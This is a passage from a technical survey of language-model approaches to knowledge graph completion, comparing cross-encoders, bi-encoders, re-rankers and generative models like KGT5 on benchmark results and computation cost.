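The lowest, 4.1%, comes from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Augmented Text Representation Learning for Efficient Knowledge Graph Completion*, which introduced a faster rival called StAR. Youn and Tagkopoulos (2022) list the same figure in *KGLM*. Kim and colleagues ran KG-BERT themselves with the original settings and got 9.5%, along with a Hits@10 of 49.7 and a mean rank of 108, both slightly worse than the original figures. The 11.0% appears in the KG-LLM paper, where Yao and colleagues took results from the original papers or reproduced them. The KG-BERT paper has no such figure, so this one is presumably from their own rerun.

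Other measures differ much less. The MRR is 0.216 in the comparison with a Hits@1 of 4.1%, and 0.219 in the rerun by Kim and colleagues, where Hits@1 is 9.5%. The comparison places 30.2% of right answers in the top three, against 24.3% in the rerun. The evaluations therefore differ mostly in which answers come first and which come second or third. None of the papers explains this. The cause could be different training runs, different rules for tied scores, or a different decision on whether the entity in the question may itself be an answer. In one example from Kim and colleagues, KG-BERT ranked "systems software" as its own broader category, just ahead of the right answer, "programme". If the entity in the question were removed from the candidates, the right answer would come first and count as a hit.

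A paper that cites only one of these values, especially the 4.1%, may overstate a new method's improvement over KG-BERT. But all three are far below RotatE's 42.8%, so KG-BERT is poor at naming the single right answer whichever value is correct.

### Extensions that still read the whole triple

Several groups kept KG-BERT's design and tried to repair its rankings through training. Kim and colleagues trained one BERT on three tasks, each with its own small output layer. Two of them were KG-BERT's true-or-false task and its relation prediction task. The third made up for the missing comparison between triples with a margin loss:

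L = max(0, s(false) − s(true) + 0.1)

If the true triple scores 0.90 and the false one 0.85, the margin loss is 0.05, and it reaches zero only when the gap is at least 0.1. On WN18RR, adding relation prediction alone raised Hits@1 from 9.5 to 17.7, adding the margin loss alone raised it to 13.0, and adding both raised it to 20.3. The margin loss may have helped less because the paper describes the false triples as random replacements, even though its stated aim was to separate the right answer from similar-looking ones. On FB15k-237 the gains were smaller, from 14.4 to 17.2 for Hits@1 and from 42.7 to 45.8 for Hits@10.

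Another remedy is to add training triples. *Data Augmented Knowledge Graph Completion via Pre-trained Language Models* (Liu, Omran and Taylor, 2023) joins pairs of facts into new ones. It combines (Anthony Albanese, born in city, Sydney) and (Sydney, located in, Australia) into a triple that links Albanese to Australia through the relation "born in city, located in", leaving out Sydney. These two-step triples contain some of the graph structure otherwise missing from KG-BERT's input, and they enlarged the WN18RR training set by 158%.

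Hits@10 on WN18RR rose from 52.4 to 62.4 and the mean rank improved from 97 to 85. Another method takes triples from automatically learned rules and randomly blanks out parts of the relation's vector. Combined with the two-step triples, it raised Hits@10 to 63.0 but worsened the mean rank to 156. The two-step triples also helped with relations that have few training examples. Hits@10 rose from 50.7 to 57.8 on the 50 rarest relations of FB15k-237, and from 17.4 to 21.9 on NELL-ONE, a graph designed for such tests, though the mean rank on NELL-ONE worsened from 218 to 258.

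*Multi-task Pre-training Language Model for Semantic Network Completion* (2022) combined several training tasks with additional triples made from inverse relations. It improved Hits@10 on WN18RR by 5% over the previous best result and reached 100% on UMLS. The original KG-BERT had already scored 99.0 on UMLS, a medical graph with only 135 entities, so there was little room for improvement.

In KGLM, Youn and Tagkopoulos replaced KG-BERT's two segment vectors with one for entities and a separate one for each relation in each direction, so "daughter of" and its inverse get different vectors. They also pretrained RoBERTa-Large further on text made from the graph's triples, both forwards and backwards, then fine-tuned it with ten negatives per true triple. The final score is the average of the triple's scores in the two directions.

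| Model on WN18RR | Mean rank | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE, for comparison | 3,340 | 42.8 | 57.1 |
| KG-BERT | 97 | 4.1 to 11.0 | 52.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, three tasks | 89 | 20.3 | 59.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, two-step triples | 85 | not given | 62.4 |
| KGLM | 40 | 33.0 | 74.1 |

KGLM has the best mean rank and Hits@10 in the table, but its new vectors explain little of its Hits@1. The model reached 33.1 with continued pretraining alone and 32.2 with the vectors alone. Youn and Tagkopoulos did not test a version with neither addition, so much of the improvement over KG-BERT could come from the larger network, the extra negatives or the two-way scoring. On FB15k-237, KGLM's Hits@10 was 46.8, below RotatE's 53.3.

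The pretrained model is an obvious thing to change for specialised graphs. In *Triple Classification for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Completion*, Jaradeh, Stocker and Singh (2021) built exBERT by replacing BERT with SciBERT, which was pretrained on 1.14 million scientific papers, and adding entity types and synonyms of the relation labels to the text. Triple-classification accuracy rose from KG-BERT's 95.1% to 97.1% on a graph of research contributions and from 93.3% to 96.0% on a graph of machine learning results. They did not test SciBERT and the added text separately, so either could be responsible. KG-BERT remained more accurate on general relations such as "related to".

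Their link prediction figures are unreliable. On the graph of research contributions they report a Hits@10 of 87.4% and a mean rank of 1.80, which cannot both be right. A Hits@10 of 87.4% means that 12.6% of the right answers rank 11th or lower, so even if all the others rank first, the mean rank is at least 0.874 × 1 + 0.126 × 11 = 2.26. KG-BERT's figures on the same graph, 86.1% and 2.03, are incompatible for the same reason.

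### The cost of ranking, and whether the gains justify it

None of these extensions removes the main practical problem, which is that a cross-encoder needs a separate pass through BERT for every score. A full WN18RR evaluation requires roughly 257 million scores (3,134 × 2 × 40,943). Training takes only about 2.6 million passes, although each one takes a few times more computation because it also updates the parameters. KGLM doubles the evaluation to about 513 million passes because it reads each candidate in both directions, and Youn and Tagkopoulos name long training and inference times as a major limitation.

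Wang and colleagues put KG-BERT's evaluation time on WN18RR at 32 hours, or about 18 seconds per question, and at 92 hours with RoBERTa-Large in place of BERT. On FB15k-237 they report 30 days. FB15k-237 has fewer entities but more test triples, so it needs about 595 million passes, only 2.3 times as many as WN18RR. Most of the extra time comes from longer inputs. The commands that Yao and colleagues published with their code allow 50 tokens per triple on WN18RR and 150 on FB15k-237, and tripling the length means about nine times the work in self-attention. Lv and colleagues also report nearly a month for a single dataset. At the WN18RR speed, the Wikidata5M test set would take about eight months. Faster hardware shortens these times but does not reduce the number of passes.

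Only link prediction requires this much computation. Checking all 47,466 test triples of FB13 takes one pass each, which takes minutes in total, and the relation version needs one pass per question. A cross-encoder can also check a short list of candidate facts with little compute.

Kocijan and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Knowledge Base Completion Meets Transfer Learning*, concluded that pretraining on language "hardly justifies the enormous computational cost" and considered KG-BERT "completely impractical for link prediction". They estimated that evaluating KG-BERT on ReVerb45K, a small graph of facts extracted from text, would take more than 14 days, while every other model they ran needed a couple of minutes at most.

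They also criticize the quality of KG-BERT's predictions. On FB15k-237, the embedding model TuckER had a Hits@10 of 54.5 without any pretraining, against KG-BERT's 42.0. Another embedding model, 5\*E, had a slightly better mean rank there, 152 against 153. KG-BERT's mean rank remained exceptional only on WN18RR, where it was 97.

Kocijan and Lukasiewicz proposed a form of pretraining that needs less compute. They trained small networks on 30 million facts extracted from Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on the target graph. On ReVerb45K their best model reached an MRR of 0.382, compared with 0.332 for OKGIT, a method that uses BERT. When they instead pretrained the same networks to predict the next word of Wikipedia, the results were 2 to 3% worse than with no pretraining. This suggests that pretraining on facts can be more useful than pretraining on running text, at least for a small network.

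The objection is strong for link prediction on graphs like Freebase, where the later cross-encoders described above did not overturn it. It is weaker on WN18RR, where KGLM's Hits@10 of 74.1 is well above the 58.3 of the best model that Kocijan and Lukasiewicz ran, though KGLM takes even more computation. It does not apply to triple classification, which they did not test and where KG-BERT was accurate and practical to run.

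A model that doesn't take the tail as input can avoid a separate pass for each candidate. Gul, Naim and Bhat (2024), in *A Contextualized BERT model for Knowledge Graph Completion*, give BERT the head, its neighbours in the graph, the relation, and other entities that occur with that relation. A final layer then produces a probability distribution over all the entities, much as KG-BERT's relation version does over relations. The model, CAB-KGC, needs no descriptions or negative triples and answers each question in a single pass. Its Hits@1 was 32.2 on FB15k-237 and 63.7 on WN18RR, the latter several times KG-BERT's score.

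Those results need some caution because CAB-KGC predicts only tails, while the standard test also requires predicting heads. Gul and colleagues also do not say whether they removed the test triples from the graph before collecting the neighbours. If they did not, the input could contain the answer. The output layer has one row of weights per entity, about 31 million weights for WN18RR, all learned in training. Like an embedding model, CAB-KGC therefore cannot suggest an entity absent from training, whereas KG-BERT can.

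## Ranking thousands of candidates at an affordable cost

A cross-encoder such as KG-BERT is slow at link prediction because it reprocesses each candidate entity for every query. If "note" is a candidate for 6,000 queries, the network processes the definition of "note" 6,000 times. A bi-encoder instead turns the query (the known entity and the relation) into one vector and each candidate entity into another, then compares the two with a little arithmetic. The candidate vectors do not depend on the query, so the program computes them once and stores them.

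On the WN18RR test, a bi-encoder needs one pass through the language model for each of the 6,268 queries and one for each of the 40,943 entities, or 47,211 in total. KG-BERT needs 257 million, about 5,400 times as many. The bi-encoder's passes are also shorter, since each covers only part of the triple. The program still has to compare 257 million pairs of vectors, but a graphics card can do that in seconds when each vector has 768 numbers.

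A bi-encoder is faster, but it has to fit whatever information any candidate might require into one query vector before it has seen any of them, whereas a cross-encoder processes the query again with each candidate.

### StAR: a split triple with two scores

StAR, the faster rival to KG-BERT from Wang, Shen and colleagues, copies its split from TransE. The head and relation form one text and the tail forms the other, and a single network encodes both, giving a vector **u** for the query and a vector **v** for the tail. StAR then computes two scores:

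- A small classifier takes **u**, **v**, their difference and their position-by-position product, and outputs the probability that the triple is true.
- A distance score, −‖**u** − **v**‖, is higher the closer the two vectors are, as in TransE.

Training combines KG-BERT's cross-entropy loss on the classifier's score with a margin loss on the second score. The published rankings use only the classifier's score, but the choice makes little difference because the two scores had a correlation of 0.94. The cross-entropy loss contributed more to ranking accuracy. Removing it lowered MRR on WN18RR from 0.401 to 0.337, while removing the margin loss lowered MRR only to 0.399 and Hits@10 from 70.9 to 68.5.

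StAR took 54 minutes to evaluate on WN18RR, compared with 32 hours for KG-BERT, and 6.5 hours on FB15k-237, compared with 30 days. These speedups are well short of a factor of 5,400, partly because StAR has to run its classifier on every pair and partly because it looks for a missing head by pairing every entity with the relation. Covering a whole graph therefore takes one pass per entity plus one for each combination of entity and relation. That makes about 491,000 passes for WN18RR and 3.5 million for FB15k-237, which has 237 relations.

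On WN18RR, StAR ranked the right answer in the top ten more often than RotatE did (70.9% against 57.1%) but ranked it first less often (a Hits@1 of 24.3% against 42.8%). For the question (sensitive, derivationally related form, ?), where the test set's answer is "sense", StAR ranked "sensitive" itself first and "sense" eighth, behind words such as "sensitivity" and "sensibility". Removing the question's own entity from the candidates raised Hits@1 to 32.8%.

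RotatE has the opposite strengths, so Wang, Shen and colleagues combined the two models:

final score = α · StAR score + (1 − α) · RotatE score

A small network sets StAR's weight, α, for each question, based on how similar the leading candidates are to other entities and how closely the two models agree on them. If the question contains an entity absent from training, α is 1 and RotatE has no influence. The combined system reorders only StAR's top 1,000 candidates. It reached an MRR of 0.551 on WN18RR, compared with 0.476 for RotatE alone. A plain average of the two scores came close, at 0.524, but had a much worse mean rank, 540 instead of 46. New entities probably explain most of that gap in mean rank. On the 209 test triples that contain one, RotatE had an MRR of 0.007 and StAR had 0.384.

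### SimKGC: many more wrong answers per question

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued in *SimKGC* that text-based models ranked candidates poorly because they were trained with too few negatives. RotatE typically trains with 64 negatives per true triple, while text-based models used about five because each negative required a pass through the network.

SimKGC uses two copies of BERT-base that start with the same weights but are updated separately during training. The first encodes the head's description together with the relation, and the second encodes the tail's description. Each copy averages its final token vectors and scales the result to length 1. The score φ(h, r, t) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals their dot product because both have length 1.

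For every training triple, SimKGC adds a reversed one with the word "inverse" in front of the relation, so a question about a missing head becomes one about a missing tail. This brings the count for WN18RR down to 47,211. SimKGC cuts descriptions to 50 tokens. On WN18RR and FB15k-237, it also adds the names of the entity's neighbours in the training graph to very short descriptions, so its input is not purely descriptive text. During training, it leaves the correct answer out of these names.

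The loss, called InfoNCE, compares the right answer with all the wrong ones at once:

L = −ln [ e^((φ⁺ − γ)/τ) / ( e^((φ⁺ − γ)/τ) + Σ e^(φᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here φ⁺ is the score of the right answer and φᵢ is the score of wrong answer i. The margin γ, set to 0.02, lowers the right answer's score slightly, so it has to beat the wrong answers by more. The temperature τ starts at 0.05 and changes during training. The following invented example for (Steve Jobs, founded, ?) uses γ = 0.02 and τ = 0.05.

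| Candidate | Cosine | Exponent | e to that power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Inc. (right) | 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 11.6 | 109,098 | 64.4% |
| Microsoft | 0.55 | 11 | 59,874 | 35.3% |
| Cupertino | 0.30 | 6 | 403 | 0.2% |
| Lake Geneva | 0.10 | 2 | 7 | 0.004% |

The loss is −ln 0.644 = 0.44. Training pushes each wrong answer's score down in proportion to its share, so it pushes Microsoft down 148 times as strongly as Cupertino. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio would be only 1.6. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the plausible wrong answers, although some of those may be true facts that the graph lacks. The margin raises the loss from 0.32 to 0.44, so training pushes harder to widen Apple's existing lead.

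SimKGC gets its negatives from three sources:

- **The same batch.** SimKGC trains on 1,024 triples at a time, and the right tails of the other 1,023 serve as wrong answers for each question. Their vectors already exist, so they cost almost nothing.
- **Earlier batches.** The program keeps the tail vectors of the previous two batches, which adds 2,048 negatives. They are slightly out of date because the network has changed since, so they count at half weight.
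- **The head entity itself.** This single negative teaches the model not to answer "sensitive" with "sensitive".

Together they give up to 3,072 negatives per question, since the program skips any that the graph lists as true.

At test time, SimKGC adds 0.05 to the score of every candidate within five links of the head in the training graph for WN18RR, or within two links for the other graphs. This graph-based re-ranking raised MRR on Wikidata5M only from 0.355 to 0.358, and it cannot help new entities, which have no links yet. *KG-FIT* (2024) compares SimKGC with other methods on the biomedical graph PrimeKG and omits re-ranking for fairness, because re-ranking favours entities already known to be near the head.

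### What SimKGC gained, and where

| Model | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@1 | WN18RR Hits@10 | FB15k-237 MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@1 | FB15k-237 Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.476 | 42.8 | 57.1 | 0.338 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| TuckER | 0.470 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 0.358 | 26.6 | 54.4 |
| StAR | 0.401 | 24.3 | 70.9 | 0.296 | 20.5 | 48.2 |
| StAR with RotatE | 0.551 | 45.9 | 73.2 | 0.365 | 26.6 | 56.2 |
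| SimKGC | 0.666 | 58.7 | 80.0 | 0.336 | 24.9 | 51.1 |

Earlier text-based models were weak at placing the correct entity at the top of the ranking. SimKGC fixed this on WN18RR, but on FB15k-237 it only matched RotatE and did worse than TuckER.

The next table gives the results for both Wikidata5M splits.

| Model | Seen: MRR | Seen: Hits@1 | Seen: Hits@10 | New: MRR | New: Hits@1 | New: Hits@10 |
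|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.290 | 23.4 | 39.0 | cannot answer | cannot answer | cannot answer |
| KEPLER | 0.210 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 0.402 | 22.2 | 73.0 |
| SimKGC | 0.358 | 31.3 | 44.1 | 0.714 | 60.9 | 91.7 |

SimKGC took about 40 minutes on two graphics cards to encode about 4.6 million entities. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that a cross-encoder would need 3,000 hours, or about four months. SimKGC clearly outperforms the other models both on entities seen in training and on new ones. New entities look easier only because the model ranks 7,475 candidates for them, compared with about 4.6 million for seen ones.

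To find out where the gain came from, they varied the loss and the number of negatives on WN18RR, using only negatives from the same batch.

| Loss | Negatives | MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 255 | 0.644 | 53.8 |
| InfoNCE | 5 | 0.488 | 31.9 |
| Margin loss | 255 | 0.395 | 28.5 |
| Margin loss | 5 | 0.380 | 27.5 |
| Margin loss weighted towards hard negatives | 255 | 0.578 | 48.5 |

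With 1,023 negatives and InfoNCE, MRR reached 0.671. Extra negatives helped little with the ordinary margin loss, which required the correct answer to outscore each negative by 0.8. In the example above, the correct answer leads Microsoft, Cupertino and Lake Geneva by less than that, so the loss pushes all three down equally, and hundreds of easy negatives outweigh the few hard ones. Giving the hard negatives more weight in the same loss closed most of the gap with InfoNCE.

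The other two sources of negatives did not help on WN18RR, where the full model scored 0.666, compared with 0.671 using same-batch negatives alone. On Wikidata5M, however, using the head entity as a negative raised Hits@1 for new entities from 39.5 to 60.7. Without this negative, the model often relied on matching words and returned the head entity itself.

### Why FB15k-237 was different

Wang, Zhao and colleagues point to the density of the graph. An average entity has about 37 links in FB15k-237 and about four in WN18RR. Where entities have many links, an embedding model has plenty of training data, and the right answer often follows from a pattern of links that no description mentions. They also cite earlier work which found that many FB15k-237 test facts cannot be predicted from the available information.

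The type of text probably matters too. A WordNet definition usually names the broader category of the word it defines, and derivationally related words look alike, so the text often nearly gives the answer. By contrast, a short biography of an actor seldom lists every film in the test set.

Later error analysis fits the density explanation. In *Subgraph-Aware Training of Language Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the wrong answers StAR and SimKGC ranked above the right one tended to be close to the head entity in the graph and to have many links. A dense graph has many such entities near each head entity.

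The size of SimKGC's advantage on WN18RR is less certain than the table suggests. *LambdaKG* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software library that includes SimKGC, reports an MRR of 0.608 and a Hits@1 of 42.5 from its own run, against 0.666 and 58.7 in the original SimKGC paper. It does not explain the difference. With the lower scores, SimKGC would still be far ahead of RotatE on MRR but only equal to it on Hits@1.

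### Recall and re-rank

The other way to reduce computation keeps the cross-encoder but runs it on fewer candidates. A faster model ranks all the entities, and the cross-encoder rescores only the top X. With X at 50, the WN18RR test takes 313,400 cross-encoder passes, about 800 times fewer than a full ranking. Lv and colleagues used this scheme in PKGC. *Text-Augmented Open Knowledge Graph Completion via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) describes PKGC as taking the top candidates from an embedding model, shuffling them, and reranking them with the language model.

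*Robust Knowledge Graph Completion with Stacked Convolutions and a Student Re-Ranking Network* (Lovelace, Newman-Griffis and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to sparse graphs, including a medical one with 77,316 entities. Its first model uses entity vectors that BERT computes once from the names and descriptions, so it can handle entities with few links. A fine-tuned BERT then reads the best candidates as complete triples. It is trained partly on the first model's scores, because the true-or-false labels of an incomplete graph contain errors. On the largest graph, re-ranking cut the number of triples to read by a factor of more than 7,700, to about ten per question, and reduced the evaluation time from an estimated two months to under 15 minutes.

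*CEAR* (2021) puts the names of all the top candidates into one sentence, so BERT can compare them directly in a single pass. BERT's input length limits how many candidates it can compare this way.

The first model limits how well the re-ranker can do. TuckER ranks the right answer in its top ten for 52.6% of WN18RR questions, so a re-ranker that receives only those ten can rank the right answer first for at most 52.6% of questions. SimKGC alone ranks it first for 58.7%. If the first model is an embedding model, an entity it wasn't trained on would also reach the re-ranker only by chance.

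A longer candidate list is more likely to include the right answer but takes more computation to rescore. In *CascadER*, Safavi, Downey and Hope (2022) vary the length by question. An embedding model scores every candidate, then StAR, KG-BERT or both rescore a shrinking list. A small network uses the scores for each question to predict the right answer's likely rank. Its training loss penalizes a list that is too short more than one that is too long. If the parameter controlling this imbalance is 0.9 and the right answer is at rank 40, the loss is 9 for a predicted length of 30 and 1 for a predicted length of 50.

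On CoDEx-M, which has 17,050 entities, the embedding model needed less than a minute. Also running a bi-encoder on every pair took about three hours, and also running a cross-encoder on every pair took over 11 days. CascadER had a limit of 24 hours on this graph and 6 hours on WN18RR. The table gives mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model alone | 0.478 | 0.356 | 0.337 |
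| Embedding model with StAR on every pair | 0.539 | 0.364 | 0.355 |
| CascadER | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.383 |

CascadER did worse than SimKGC on WN18RR but clearly better on FB15k-237, where it keeps what the embedding model learned from the links. It does this by adding the language model's score, with a weight, to the earlier score. When Safavi and colleagues let the language model's score replace the earlier score instead, MRR on CoDEx-M dropped to 0.311, below that of the embedding model alone. They also compared a cross-encoder scoring a few candidates with a bi-encoder scoring many, giving each about 1,000 seconds of computation on FB15k-237. The cross-encoder did slightly better in this one comparison, with an MRR of 0.374 against 0.368.

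### Text encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent gains have come mostly from better negatives. SATKGC, which Ko and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, has the same two-encoder design as SimKGC but chooses its batches differently. A random batch contains mostly absurd wrong answers, like the Lake Geneva example. SATKGC draws each batch from one neighbourhood of the graph, collected by a random walk biased towards entities with few links. The wrong answers are then close to the head, as SimKGC's errors tended to be. The loss also gives more weight to the closest wrong answers and to triples whose tails have many links. The figures below are MRR.

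| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5M, seen | Wikidata5M, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.476 | 0.338 | 0.290 | cannot answer |
| RotatE with 2025 negative sampling | 0.477 | 0.340 | not given | cannot answer |
| SimKGC | 0.666 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.714 |
| SATKGC | 0.694 | 0.370 | 0.408 | 0.767 |

The second row comes from a comparison in *How Many and How Much?* (2026). Embedding models' scores have barely changed, at least with RotatE's formula. With SATKGC, text encoders slightly outscored RotatE on FB15k-237, but its 0.370 is still below CascadER's 0.386. SATKGC scored 0.349 on the same dataset with random batches instead of neighbourhoods.

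Larger encoders did not reliably improve ranking accuracy. On FB15k-237, replacing BERT-base with BERT-large lowered SATKGC's MRR from 0.366 to 0.339. On WN18RR, however, the largest encoder, DeBERTa-large, gave the best MRR, 0.706.

Ko and colleagues also compared SATKGC with KoPA, which fine-tunes the LLM Alpaca. Ranking every entity with KoPA would have taken an estimated 111 hours, so both models ranked the correct tail entity among 1,000 random entities from a version of FB15k-237. SATKGC reached an MRR of 0.569 and KoPA 0.483. The comparison covers only one LLM from 2023, so it does not show how current LLMs would do. Random candidates are also easier to reject than those a first-stage model would select.

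*Joint Pre-Encoding Representation and Structure Embedding* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues) saves time and memory by encoding all descriptions once, before training starts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Path-enhanced Pre-trained Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion* that most language-model methods learn from single triples and miss longer chains of links, so their model also generates paths through the graph.

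Text encoders are now often components of LLM systems. *SLiNT* (2025) pairs an LLM with vectors from a separate encoder. SimKGC's vectors gave its best results on WN18RR, while CoLE's were better on FB15k-237. In *Tokenization, Fusion and Decoupling* (2026), the LLM processes the query once, and the system compares its final vector with two stored sets of entity vectors, one from text and one from TuckER. This saves computation in the same way as a bi-encoder, with the LLM as the query encoder. LLM systems also use recall and re-rank. In *KC-GenRe* (2024), TuckER proposes the candidates and LLaMA-7B reorders them. Baci and colleagues describe two more LLM systems, KG-LLM and LinkGPT, that first use retrieval to reduce the number of candidates.

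## Having a large language model write the missing entity

Unlike bi-encoders and re-rankers, a generative language model can work without a list of candidates. It takes (Steve Jobs, founded, ?) as text and writes the name of a company. The computation needed for an answer then depends on the length of the name and hardly at all on the size of the graph. But the program still has to score the name, match it to an entity and decide whether it counts as right. How researchers handled these steps explains a good part of their published results.

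### KGT5: a small network that writes names

*Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla, 2022) introduced KGT5. It has the architecture of T5-small, a Google model of about 60 million parameters, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Saxena and colleagues started from random weights instead of T5's pretrained ones, so KGT5 learns only from the graph and the names in it.

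Each training triple gives two examples. For (Barack Obama, born in, United States), one example has the input "predict tail: barack obama | born in" and the target output "united states". The other has the head, "barack obama", as its target output. Because the program has to translate each output back into an entity, every entity needs a unique name. Where two entities share a name, the program appends a one-line description, or an identification number if the graph has no description.

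Like the version of KG-BERT that predicts relations, KGT5 trains without negative triples. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000. The loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of the missing entity's name.

To answer a question, KGT5 samples 500 names token by token from the decoder's probabilities and ranks the distinct names by score. Entities it never samples get a score of −∞. On the Wikidata5M test, KGT5 generates about 5.1 million names (5,133 × 2 × 500), whereas a full ranking takes 47 billion scores. This advantage disappears on a small graph such as WN18RR, where KGT5 generates 3.1 million names and a bi-encoder needs only 47,211 passes.

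Random drawing also misses unlikely answers. An answer with probability p appears at least once in 500 draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is 99% for p = 0.01 but only 39% for p = 0.001. Beam search, which extends the most probable partial names at each step, avoids this randomness, but Saxena and colleagues found that a beam of 50 names did far worse than 50 random draws, a known problem with wide beams.

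### How a written name gets a score

The score of a name is the probability that the model writes it, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(t | h, r) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the name t, and every factor also depends on the question. KGT5 adds the logarithms of the factors, which gives the same ranking.

No factor can exceed 1, so each extra token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, which favours short names. In the following invented example for (Steve Jobs, founded, ?), the company's name splits into three tokens and its rival's is a single token.

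| Candidate | Token probabilities | Product | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Inc. (right) | "Apple" 0.5, "Inc" 0.7, "." 0.9 | 0.315 | −0.385 |
| IBM | "IBM" 0.35 | 0.350 | −1.050 |

The product ranks IBM first, although the model was more likely to begin with "Apple". Some of the probability lost after "Apple" may have gone to "Apple Computer", the company's older name. In that case the right answer loses mainly because it has two names, rather than because the model is uncertain about the fact.

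Averaging the logarithms puts Apple first, but it has the opposite fault of favouring long names with predictable endings. Once a model has written "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are almost certain to follow. If "Massachusetts" had a probability of 0.05 and the three remaining tokens had probabilities near 1, the average would be −0.75, and the university would rank above IBM as an answer to which company Jobs founded. KGT5 averages over the tokens in its training loss but uses the sum for ranking.

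*The Maskability Index* (2026) uses another average, called DepthRank, to measure how readily a model produces a known right answer. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability at each step, then averages the ranks of the right ones. "Apple", "Inc" and "." would presumably each rank first, for a DepthRank of 1, the best possible, while "IBM" would get 2. A name's length no longer worsens its score, but the score also ignores how much more probable the first-ranked token is than the others.

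### What KGT5 achieved

| Model on Wikidata5M | Parameters | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 2,400 million | 0.290 | 23.4 | 39.0 |
| ComplEx | 614 million | 0.308 | 25.5 | 39.8 |
| KGT5 | 60 million | 0.300 | 26.7 | 36.5 |
| KGT5 combined with ComplEx | 674 million | 0.336 | 28.6 | 42.6 |

KGT5 matched embedding models ten to forty times its size. It scored higher than they did on Hits@1 and lower on Hits@10, as one would expect of a method that samples a limited number of names. SimKGC did better the same year, with an MRR of 0.358.

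The combined system takes ComplEx's answer if the training graph already lists an answer to the question, and KGT5's otherwise. Saxena and colleagues chose this rule after sorting the test questions by the number of answers already known. When none were known, KGT5 had an MRR of 0.624 and ComplEx 0.534. With one to ten, KGT5 scored 0.215 and ComplEx 0.351, and with more than ten both were close to zero. KGT5 is therefore better suited to predicting a person's birthplace than a missing member of a large organisation.

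On WikiKG90Mv2, a graph of 91 million entities, KGT5 reached an MRR of 0.221 on the validation triples, compared with 0.206 for a model with 18.2 billion parameters. Part of KGT5's score comes from copying, because many of the validation triples resemble (Giovanni Bensi, family name, Bensi), which a model can complete from the name alone. Some definitions in WN18RR also contain the answer. For example, the definition of "hylidae" calls it an amphibian family, and the right answer is "amphibian family".

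### Reruns and related models

Published Hits@1 scores for KGT5 differ even more than those for KG-BERT.

| Who ran KGT5 | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | 48.7 | 21.0 | 36.8 |
| Xie and colleagues (LambdaKG) | 17.9 | 10.8 | not given |
| Yao and colleagues (KG-LLM) | 10.1 | not given | 4.8 |

Yao and colleagues trained KGT5 on their own prompts and probably scored its answers by a different rule, which would account for some of the gap. Xie and colleagues do not explain their gap. A new method that beats only the two lower KGT5 scores has not improved on the score first reported for KGT5.

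Two other generators, GenKGC and KG-S2S, appeared around the same time. GenKGC restricts the decoder so that its output matches the graph. In the LambdaKG runs, it reached a Hits@1 of 39.6 on WN18RR and 19.2 on FB15k-237, about twice KGT5's scores there. KG-S2S uses one text-generating model for ordinary graphs, graphs with dated facts, and questions about new entities.

In *Leveraging Graph Structure in Seq2Seq Models for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, Luu, Thapa and colleagues (2026) reran KGT5 and KG-S2S on CoDEx, a set of three graphs from Wikidata, and reported the results as mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

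| Model | CoDEx-S (2,034 entities) | CoDEx-M (17,050) | CoDEx-L (77,951) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-S2S | 0.269 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| KGT5 | 0.344 | 0.276 | 0.267 |
| Embedding model | 0.465 (ComplEx) | 0.337 (ComplEx) | 0.309 (TuckER) |

Generative models score lower than embedding models on all three graphs, but KGT5's gap narrows from 0.121 to 0.042 as the graphs get larger and sparser. This is consistent with its good results on Wikidata5M.

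Generation has an even greater advantage on sparser graphs. In *Joint Knowledge Base Completion and Question Answering*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) cut two extracts of Wikidata to 50% or 30% of their training triples and tested 13 existing methods on predicting tails. These results are for one extract with half its training triples left.

| Model | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.055 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
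| ComplEx | 0.178 | 12.7 | 27.7 |
| SimKGC | 0.480 | 40.0 | 63.2 |
| SATKGC | 0.510 | 42.7 | 66.9 |
| DIFT, a fine-tuned LLM from 2024 | 0.536 | 47.4 | 64.9 |
| KGT5 | 0.543 | 50.9 | 61.0 |
| JCQL | 0.630 | 59.9 | 69.3 |

Liu and colleagues' JCQL is also a T5-small network. Its input includes a description of the head and some related triples along with the question, and it continues training on facts that the LLM GPT-4o-mini finds while answering questions about the graph. The embedding scores are suspiciously low, especially RotatE's, and every existing method ran at its default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison between KGT5 and DIFT is more informative because, on this graph, KGT5 did as well as DIFT's fine-tuned LLM, though it has only about 60 million parameters and was never trained on general text.

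### KG-LLM: tuning a large model on triples

Yao and colleagues moved from small networks to LLMs with billions of parameters and used one method for all three completion tasks. The prompt is a yes/no question for triple classification, a question with a list of options for relation prediction, and an unfinished sentence or a question for link prediction. The model should reply "Yes, this is true." to a true triple and state the complete fact, such as "Steve Jobs founded Apple Inc.", in the other two tasks.

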